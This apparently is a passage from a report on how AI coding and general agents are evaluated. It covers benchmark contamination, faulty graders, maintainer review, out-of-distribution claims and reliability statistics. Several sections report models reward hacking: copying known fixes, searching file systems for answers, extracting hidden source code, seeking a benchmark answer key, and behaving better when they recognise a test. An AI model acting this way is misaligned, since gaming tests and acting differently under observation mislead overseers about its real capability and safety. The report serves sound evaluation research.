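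OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The audit does not fully support this conclusion, because it shows that models remember some of the solutions but does not measure how much this raises their scores.

### Graders that make mistakes

OpenAI's other reason was that many of the tests were faulty. It asked experienced engineers to examine 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the full 500, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

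Most of these faults make the grader reject correct work. In one task, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another, the description covers only one of the three bugs the original programmer fixed, but the tests check all three. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score an agent could earn fairly would be about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%.

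Faulty tests also give an advantage to agents that have memorised the answers. An agent that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes, while one that understands the bug equally well but has never seen the repair fails. This could determine the ranking near the top of the leaderboard, where most of the remaining tasks are hard or faulty.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Within eight months, the best models' success rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

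If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of a model's 80.3% score must come from broken tasks. Weak tests could explain part of this. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of tasks was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

### Would anyone accept the work?

A repair that passes sound tests may still not be good enough to use. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written repairs (METR, 2026). Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair.

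Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68%. METR divided all the approval rates by 0.68, so an approval rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 points lower on average than their scores from the automated tests. Maintainers would not have accepted about half of the repairs that passed the tests.

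The maintainers rejected some repairs only because the code was untidy or unconventional. Other repairs did not fix the reported bug, or broke something else. Human contributors can normally respond to comments, but each agent had only one attempt, so these rejections do not prove that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The study also tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The result applies to unrevised work, so it matters most to a company that plans to use an agent with little human review.

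*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's code. Lu, Pan and colleagues work for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each task, and listed their conditions for accepting a change. An agent that misses any condition scores zero on the task. If it meets them all, its score also depends on qualities such as readability.

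One task asks the agent to send every warning message through a new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to the new place and the rest to the old one. Ordinary tests of the program's behaviour would not detect this, but the maintainer treats it as a reason to reject the change.

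To check the grading, each FrontierCode task's author tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a good solution that differs from the official one and confirms that it passes. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly passes bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks, more projects and 43% more conditions for acceptance than the previous version. Some conditions concern thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent has to fix both. The table compares four models' scores on both versions.

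| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Kimi K3 was 10 points behind the leading model on the old version and 28 points behind on the new one, so much of the difference between them was not visible on the easier benchmark. Stricter grading explains only part of the change, because the tasks also became harder. The scores also include points for quality, so they are not acceptance rates.

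Cognition decided not to publish the original FrontierCode tasks, to keep them out of training data. This makes memorisation less likely, but it also prevents outsiders from auditing the tasks as OpenAI audited those of SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI labels version 1.1 "Not enough info" on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page.

### Shortcuts to a passing grade

Most coding benchmarks use bugs that someone has already fixed. The fix may still be on the internet or in the project's version history, where an agent can copy it. Copying it is a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying a grader without doing the task. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI agent to examine runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that the model had retrieved 63% of its successful fixes.

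An agent that copied a repair might also have been able to write it, so the 63% figure doesn't measure how much of the score was undeserved. Rerunning the tasks without access to the answer measures this better. When Jain did this, Opus 4.8's score dropped sharply.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They counted a shortcut as confirmed only if the record contained evidence of how the agent took it, evidence that the agent did so knowingly, and evidence that the shortcut affected the grade or was meant to. The table gives their results for SWE-bench Pro. Each percentage is the share of the passed tasks they compared where the model took a shortcut in at least one passing attempt.

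| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Shortcut rates rose steeply and then fell even faster. A model that stops taking shortcuts may fail the tasks it used to pass that way, which removes them from the comparison. But this explains little of the fall, since Fable 5 had taken a shortcut on 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better behaviour, because the models did not all have the same access to the internet and to the projects' history. Shortcuts were much rarer on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the highest rate they mention was 13%.

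Removing the answers does not stop agents from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models unfamiliar problems in an environment with no answers available. Nearly every model still tried to find one, mostly on the hardest problems. Some searched the project's history and then the rest of the file system. Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments where the answers were accessible and copying them earned a reward.

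How evaluators count shortcuts can change a result far more than luck does. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

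| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. When a model cheats on a task, the run doesn't show whether it would have solved the task without cheating.

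Backtests have a similar weakness. If an error in a simulator lets strategies trade at prices that nobody could have obtained, a search through thousands of strategies will favour those that profit from the error. Unlike a trading rule, an agent can look for such errors itself, and it may do the same after deployment. An agent told to make a company's failing software tests pass could change the tests instead of fixing the software.

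### When the agent recognises the test

An agent can also work out that it is being tested. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes a case that Anthropic discovered in BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks agents to find obscure facts online. In a few runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark the question came from and looked for the answer key. It found the key in two runs and failed in 16.

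In that case, recognising the test led to worse behaviour. The opposite is more worrying for a release decision, because an agent that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested will seem safer than it is. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found that models can often recognise tests when asked. Given a record of a test and a record of real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with a human baseline of 92%.

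Anthropic's September 2025 safety report for Claude Sonnet 4.5 says the model mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns of internal activity linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. Recognising tests therefore accounted for some of its good behaviour, though the scenarios were artificial and the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

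Finance offers little guidance here, because a moving-average trading rule cannot detect that it is being tested on past prices. The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a closer precedent. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software in its diesel cars that detected the official laboratory test from signs such as steering wheel position. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

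Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by attaching measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. More laboratory tests would not have exposed the software, because the cars would have passed every time. To catch similar behaviour in an agent, evaluators can compare how it behaves in tests and in real use, or make the tests so realistic that it cannot distinguish them from real use.

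The comparison with Volkswagen has limits. Its engineers wrote their software to deceive regulators, but a language model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, if its training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests. Investigators could also find the relevant instructions in the cars' software, whereas a model's behaviour isn't written out as instructions that they could read.

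### What better testing can repair

Developers can fix many of these problems by strengthening the tests, writing new private tasks, cutting off access to answers and reading the transcripts (full records of what the agent did). *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark that asks agents to improve on published machine-learning results, follows the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and uses several of these defences. The agent being tested cannot reach the final test data, and a separate agent calculates its score with standard software. An auditing agent reads every transcript for signs of gaming, and the researchers compared its judgements with those of humans.

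Luo and colleagues tried to repair three tasks in which agents might have obtained the answers improperly. In one task, they removed the answer from the project's history and confirmed that the recorded shortcut no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. After they removed the copy, no agent reached the protected material in four further attempts, one of which passed legitimately. Testing a repair therefore requires new attempts by capable agents, as well as a check that the old shortcut fails. Even then, a stronger model may later find another shortcut.

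Blocking shortcuts can also show how much of a score came from them. In another of the tasks, agents had to reconstruct a digital model of an industrial robot, and three AI models had each passed by downloading a description of the robot. Each model then made three attempts without internet access, and only one of the nine succeeded.

Transcripts are useful only if the reader judges them correctly. Two members of Luo's team independently labelled 39 passing runs and disagreed on five about whether the agent had earned the pass, with one of them consistently stricter. They agreed on a more detailed label for 31 runs, and the automated judges matched their label on all 31. This is encouraging, but those runs were probably the clearest cases.

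Reading transcripts is a weaker defence against an agent that recognises tests, because good behaviour looks the same in a transcript whether the agent behaves well generally or only when tested. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would have to consider that it might have learned to avoid detection. METR notes that evaluators cannot rule this out with ordinary pre-release tests, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

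## What supports a claim that an agent will work on tasks unlike its tests?

Even a legitimately obtained benchmark score measures an agent's performance on only one collection of tasks. Developers often claim that the agent also works "out of distribution", on tasks unlike those in its tests. This claim is unclear unless they specify how the tasks differ. An agent tuned on Python bugs from 2025 might then be given Python bugs from 2026, bugs in Java, or a bug report in which an attacker has hidden instructions. Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others.

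### What can change between the test and the job

For the insurer that wants an agent to repair its claims software, conditions could change in at least five ways, and each needs a different test.

| What changes | Example | What the developer should keep out of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tasks | New bugs in the same claims system | Some of that system's bugs |
| The date | Next year's bugs, after several software updates | The most recent months |
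| Tools or sites | A different programming language or bug tracker | Every task that uses one of the tools |
| The domain | Answering customers' questions about claims | A whole type of work |
| People's behaviour | Engineers who wrongly reject a repair, or attackers who plant instructions | Some users' and attackers' tactics |

Sometimes deployment differs from the test only in the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent repairs 85% of Python bugs and 50% of Java bugs. It scores 81.5% on a benchmark that is 90% Python and 10% Java, but would repair 57% of bugs at a company where 20% are in Python and the rest in Java. The company can calculate this by reweighting the benchmark results for each language, without running a new test. If the benchmark had no Java tasks, the company couldn't get the agent's Java repair rate by reweighting.

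People are harder to test for because they respond to the agent. An attacker can study which inputs the agent mishandles and send more of them, so a low failure rate against last year's attacks is weak evidence of how it will handle next year's. Cooperative users can improve an agent's results, so a test without people can underestimate its usefulness. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

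### Matching the hold-out to the claim

Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024 that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out material should differ from the material its developers worked with. For an agent that only has to do one fixed kind of task under constant conditions, holding back some examples is enough. If conditions may change, the held-out material needs examples from changed conditions. An agent for a whole domain, such as web browsing, needs a test on kinds of tasks its developers have not seen, and an agent for everything needs a test on unseen domains.

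They then checked 17 agent benchmarks against this rule, counting even a stated plan to build the right hold-out as a pass. Only five passed. These included the one benchmark for a fixed task and three of the six that should have allowed for changing conditions. Among the more general benchmarks, one of the eight that covered a single domain passed, and neither of the two that covered several did. Seven of the 17 had no hold-out and no announced plan for one.

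In 2024, an agent called STeP led the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of six websites. It completed 35.8% of the tasks, more than ten percentage points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. To open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, STeP adds "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. This works until the site changes its addresses. If a task relies on 30 such steps and each has an independent 2% chance of having broken, the chance that all 30 still work is about 55%. STeP's developers wanted reusable procedures for tasks known in advance, so the design suited their purpose. But a company that chose a web agent from the leaderboard could easily have assumed that STeP would do as well on other tasks.

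To support a claim about unfamiliar websites, a developer could tune the agent on five of the six sites, test it on the sixth, and repeat this until each site has been the test site once. The number of sites limits the precision of the result. Suppose the agent's success rate varies from site to site with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. With six sites, the estimated average for new sites has a standard error of about 4.9 points (12/√6), and adding tasks to the same six sites would hardly reduce it. The usual formula for 812 independent tasks would give 1.7 points, which is far too low for a claim about unfamiliar sites.

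Since 2024, several prominent benchmarks have kept tasks secret, including FrontierCode and Humanity's First Exam. The designers of the latter, a test of elementary questions, released only about 20% of them. Secrecy makes it harder to tune an agent to the answers, but it doesn't make the test support a claim about other kinds of tasks. For example, a secret set of Python bugs doesn't test whether an agent can fix bugs in other languages.

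### Secret tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation runs a series of benchmarks made of unfamiliar puzzles and games. It reports leading scores only on "semi-private" and private task sets, to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination (answers that leak into training) (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Testing a commercial model usually means sending the tasks to its developer's computers, so a set used in this way is not completely secret. Competition entries can run offline on the fully private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain such a large gain on private tasks, though practice on similar puzzles may have contributed.

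Results on public tasks support a narrower claim. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a scaffold called Schema, in which a model writes a program for the rules of each game, checks it against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. Schema scored 99% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 with two Claude models. When it scored below 80 on a game, Schema ran the game again with the stronger model and kept the higher score, which adds some selection bias. The larger uncertainty is whether the scaffold would do as well on games that its designers could not inspect.

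An agent may score lower on a private set because it was overfitted to the public tasks or because the private tasks are harder. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. To tell these explanations apart, an organiser needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models, such as how well people new to both sets perform on each.

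### Later dates and walk-forward tests

A developer can also test the agent on tasks from after the model's training data ended, because the model cannot have memorised their solutions. In Wang's test, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked share price moves far less accurately for periods after its training data ended. Newer tasks also cover some real changes, such as new versions of software. The developer has to replace the tasks for each new model, because its training data may include the old ones.

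Finance has a more systematic version, called walk-forward testing. The researcher chooses a strategy's settings on one period of past data, tests them on the next, then moves both windows forward and repeats. With prices from 2015 to 2024, she could choose settings on 2015–2019 and test them on 2020, choose again on 2016–2020 and test on 2021, and so on up to 2024. Joining the five test years gives a record in which every trade used settings chosen from earlier data. This tests the whole procedure for updating the strategy, including how well it copes as markets change. But there is only one price history, so the test years become less reliable evidence the more often they are reused, like any other hold-out set.

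Splitting training and test data by date can still leak information when outcomes take time to arrive. Suppose a model predicts whether a share will be higher ten trading days later, and the test covers days 101 to 150. A training example from day 95 depends on the price on day 105, which is inside the test period. Purging means deleting training examples whose outcomes overlap in time with those in the test. In this case, it deletes the examples from days 91 to 100.

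If the researcher also trains on data from after the test, as some forms of cross-validation do, she has to purge days 151 to 160 too, because the outcomes of the last test examples extend to day 160. She may also leave out days 161 to 170 as an embargo, an extra gap after the test period, because market conditions persist and examples from just after the test can still contain information about the test period. Marcos López de Prado described both practices in his 2018 book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*. An ordinary walk-forward test trains only on earlier data, so it needs purging but usually no embargo.

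Both ideas adapt easily to coding agents. Suppose developers tune a scaffold on bugs reported through June and test it on bugs reported from July on. A June bug may share a cause with a July bug, and a single fix may resolve both. Purging would remove the June bug from the tuning set. A gap also helps at the training cutoff, because developers often give the cutoff only as a month. If the model's training data end in March, a cautious evaluator might use only bugs both reported and fixed after April, since people often discuss a fix publicly before anyone applies it.

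### What happens to scores when the tasks change

The best-known replication of a benchmark predates language-model agents. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new ImageNet photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. On the main new set, models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate, but their ranking hardly changed. Each one-point improvement on the old photographs corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. This suggests that researchers had not spent years fitting the noise in the old set, since the later improvements should then have shrunk or vanished on the new one.

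Small differences in how the team chose the photographs explain much of the drop. People had checked whether each photograph matched its label. When the team instead chose the photographs on which these people agreed most, accuracy was about two points higher than on the original set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found that errors in measuring this agreement had made the main new set harder than intended. Correcting for these errors left only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained. So even a careful copy of a test, with no intended change, can produce very different accuracy.

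Other tests deliberately change the questions slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants.

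The changed wording may not have caused that fall. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time, even if all four questions are equally hard. Comparing single-try accuracy on the originals and the variants would isolate the effect of the changes. Reliability over repeated runs still matters for release decisions.

The questions are also not typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam is therefore better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often a model fails on everyday questions. Wrong answers involved visual perception 73% of the time, which is a reason for concern about agents that work from screenshots. But the exam tests single answers, not agents working over many steps.

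### The same games in two setups

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays games without being told the rules or the goal. Each turn, it receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time. A score of 100% means the agent finished every level in no more actions than the median number used by people who completed that level.

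Faisal reports that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in one setup and 70.3% in another, playing games that were new to it in both. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features that the model's provider designed for long tasks. For OpenAI's models, these features keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long histories.

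OpenAI drew attention to the effect of settings on scores in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize Foundation replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The foundation has since begun to report scores both with and without such settings.

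ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier model at six levels of reasoning effort. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted setup, which kept the model's reasoning. Keeping the reasoning therefore made more difference than increasing the reasoning effort.

The setup can also determine which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. In ARC Prize's *Results*, which evidently shows each model's best score in any setup, Fable 5.2 trails GPT-6.2 by 97.72% to 100%. A company should look at scores from the setup closest to the one it will use. If its scaffold discards the model's reasoning between steps, it should not rely on the 100% figure.

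Either score is evidence that an agent can learn unfamiliar games of this kind. ARC Prize notes that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. In Kapoor and colleagues' terms, ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on held-out tasks within a domain, so its scores cannot support a claim about how an agent will perform in a different domain, such as payroll software.

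### From the test to a working company

Most tests of office work give the agent a set of files assembled for the task. *WorkWorlds* (2026) examined whether this makes the work easier. The researchers built a simulated company before writing any tasks, then gave three agents the same eight tasks in two kinds of environment. The agents passed 68.0% of the time in the pre-built company and 76.7% of the time when experts had selected the environment for the task.

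The difference came from finding the evidence, since agents passed about equally often in both environments once they had found it. Replacing one expert's selection with another's also changed the pass rate, by 6.6 points, and some agents benefited more than others from the selected environments. Eight tasks are too few to estimate the effect precisely, but the explanation is plausible because an expert who gathers the relevant files has already done part of the job.

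*AlphaEval* (2026) has 94 tasks based on the real needs of companies that use agents in their core business and that helped build the tasks. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold, scored 64.41 out of 100, but the same model scored 53.45 in the Codex scaffold. Results varied widely by domain, from 62.0 for technology research to 30.0 for human resources, so the overall average would mislead a company that wanted an agent for human resources.

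The paper describes its results as evidence of a substantial gap between research and production. The results show that these tasks are hard, but not how much an agent's performance drops in live use. This is because the tasks are themselves a benchmark, and there is no matching laboratory score to compare with the score of 64. METR's study came closer because it compared maintainers' judgements with automated test results for the same repairs.

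Reports from users add weaker evidence, since users who post their reactions are not a random sample. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, collected reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, found them mostly negative, and judged that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. A perfect score on puzzles with definite solutions doesn't rule out this complaint, because handling a manager's vague request is a different kind of task.

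A company could measure the drop in performance directly by running one configuration on both the benchmark and a random sample of its own recent work, and marking both to the same standard. Kapoor and colleagues similarly suggested in 2024 that agents tested on a simulated shop should also be tested on Amazon.

### When a ranking carries over and a level does not

Many companies only need to know which of two agents is better, and the ImageNet replication suggests that a ranking can stay the same even when every score drops. The ranking is most likely to hold when the new tasks need the same skills as the old ones and are harder for all the agents by a similar amount.

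A benchmark's ranking of agents can reverse on a different mix of tasks when the agents have different strengths. Suppose one agent repairs 85% of Python bugs and 50% of Java bugs, while another repairs 80% and 60%. The first agent scores 3.5 points higher on a benchmark that is 90% Python and 10% Java. At a company where 20% of the bugs are in Python and the rest are in Java, the second agent scores seven points higher. ARC-AGI-3 shows that changing the scaffold can also reverse a ranking. A company can trust a published ranking more if the same order holds within each kind of task the company cares about, in a scaffold like its own.

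A claim about how well an agent will perform needs stronger support than a claim that it will outperform another agent, because approval usually depends on the first. An insurer that can tolerate one wrong repair in ten gains little from knowing that its agent is better than another. It needs an error rate estimated on tasks like its own, and that estimate applies only to the kinds of change the test included. If the test held back new projects but used only clear bug reports, its result doesn't show how well the agent handles vague ones. A test also can't cover a change that nobody thought to describe, such as a new tool that returns dates in a different format.

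### Wording a claim so that someone can check it

"Our agent generalises to unfamiliar code" is almost impossible to refute, because its developer can call the code in any failure too unfamiliar. A checkable claim names the configuration, what was new about the tasks, how they were chosen, what counted as success, and what the test left out. The insurer might write:

"The agent, with the model and scaffold installed on 1 September, tried to fix 200 bugs chosen at random from those reported in the following two months. The bugs came from 20 Java services that nobody had used to tune the agent. Engineers accepted 136 of its repairs (68%) without changes. We expect a similar rate on new bugs in our other Java services. We have not tested other languages, database changes, or bug reports written by attackers."

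Someone can now collect another 200 bugs and compare the share of repairs that engineers accept. If the bugs are independent, each measured rate has a standard error of about 3.3 points and the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 4.7 points, so chance alone should rarely produce a second rate below about 59%. Bugs from the same service tend to be alike, which widens the margin somewhat. If engineers accept only 50% of the next repairs, the insurer should withdraw the claim and find out what has changed.

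## How can rare and costly failures be limited before and after release?

The insurer's engineers review every repair, so a bad one usually wastes only their time. A repair that quietly deletes claim records could do far more harm, and a test on 200 bugs would probably miss a fault that appears once in 5,000 repairs. Testing alone gives too little assurance against failures this rare, so a firm also has to limit the damage they can do.

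### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent test runs without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have a clean record only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), and a higher rate would make one even less likely. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 1%, which would mean about 100 serious failures a day at 10,000 runs a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 clean runs aren't enough to show that.

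A useful approximation, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of clean runs.

| Clean independent runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures the bound allows at 10,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every ten days |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight sets of test prompts that developers use as evidence of safety. Seven are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%. But a model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 would still have an 81% chance of giving no harmful answers on the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts.

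The bound also assumes a single planned test. If a developer keeps testing until a batch has no failures, that batch proves very little, like a good score on a hold-out set that has been used repeatedly.

Similar test runs also weaken the bound. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks, each in ten wordings. If the agent always handles all ten wordings of a task alike, there are only 30 independent runs, and the bound rises to about 10%. When the correlation is partial, statisticians divide the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 runs count as about 158 independent runs, which gives a bound of 1.9%. Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly where it matters.

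The bound may not hold at all if conditions change. Suppose all the tests were in English, but 5% of customers write in Portuguese and the agent always fails in Portuguese. The agent will then fail at least 5% of the time, however many tests it passed.

A skilled search for failures can provide more evidence than a large set of fixed prompts. Suppose a team of testers can provoke harmful behaviour in 90% of unsafe agents but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails to provoke any in a new agent, the odds that the agent is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that an agent would have to complete about 4,400 fixed prompts without causing harm to provide equally strong evidence that its harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But the team has to measure its success rate on agents known to be unsafe, and developers almost never report that rate. A hundred attempts that each build on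 the last also count as only one trial.

Developers can fix or block a type of failure once they have seen it, so they need to know how many types remain undiscovered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method for estimating how likely a naturalist is to meet a new species. The adapted method stays valid even if the developer checks the estimate after every session and stops as soon as it is low enough. In a test on records of real coding-agent sessions, with the failures sorted into 538 types, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one new session in ten would contain a new type of failure. This is weak assurance for so much testing, since at most 21% of the sessions contained any identified failure.

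### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If an agent completes a task 90% of the time, at least one of eight independent attempts is almost certain to succeed, but the chance that all eight succeed is 43% (0.9⁸).

Evaluators can estimate both pass@k and pass^k from the same runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) estimates pass@k as the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one success. With six successes in ten attempts, 116 of the 120 possible groups of three contain a success, so pass@3 is 97%. Only 20 consist entirely of successes, so pass^3 is 17%.

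Pass@k suits a programmer who can check several drafts and keep one that works. It is the wrong measure for an agent that issues refunds, because the agent may already have paid the wrong customer in a failed attempt.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that multiplying success rates gives the chance of repeated success only if the runs are independent. It also gives the wrong answer when the rate is an average over tasks of unequal difficulty. For example, an agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 50%. Multiplying that rate suggests a 3% chance of solving a task five times in a row (0.5⁵), but the agent does so on half of the tasks. A single run of each task can't reveal this pattern, and Bjarnason and colleagues note that published success rates too often rest on a single run.

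*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. A company can avoid giving an agent the tasks it never solves. The tasks it solves only sometimes are harder to manage, because people may trust the agent after one successful trial.

Repeated attempts don't help with a failure that recurs every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, gave 13 agents three attempts at each task. On the tasks labelled "B-divert", the best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, got every decision right in all three attempts on only 11% of tasks. Eleven of the other agents didn't do this on any of them.

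In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability more broadly. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks that involve web browsing and file handling. They ran each task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

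Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke rules much less often, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

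The trend depends partly on Rabanser and colleagues' decision to give equal weight to consistency, robustness and how well an agent's confidence matched its results. The τ-bench results also rest on just 26 tasks. The researchers deliberately left safety out of the average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time could still score well.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also recommends reporting each measure separately and setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. A developer who sets the minimums afterwards can choose ones that the agent has already met.

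### Forecasting failures from near misses

Counting failures ignores the fact that some clean runs came closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, use these near misses to forecast failures that have not yet happened:

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful response. This can be done by sampling many responses, or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful answer.
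2. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a line that relates the number of prompts to the highest probability among them, after transforming both, and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

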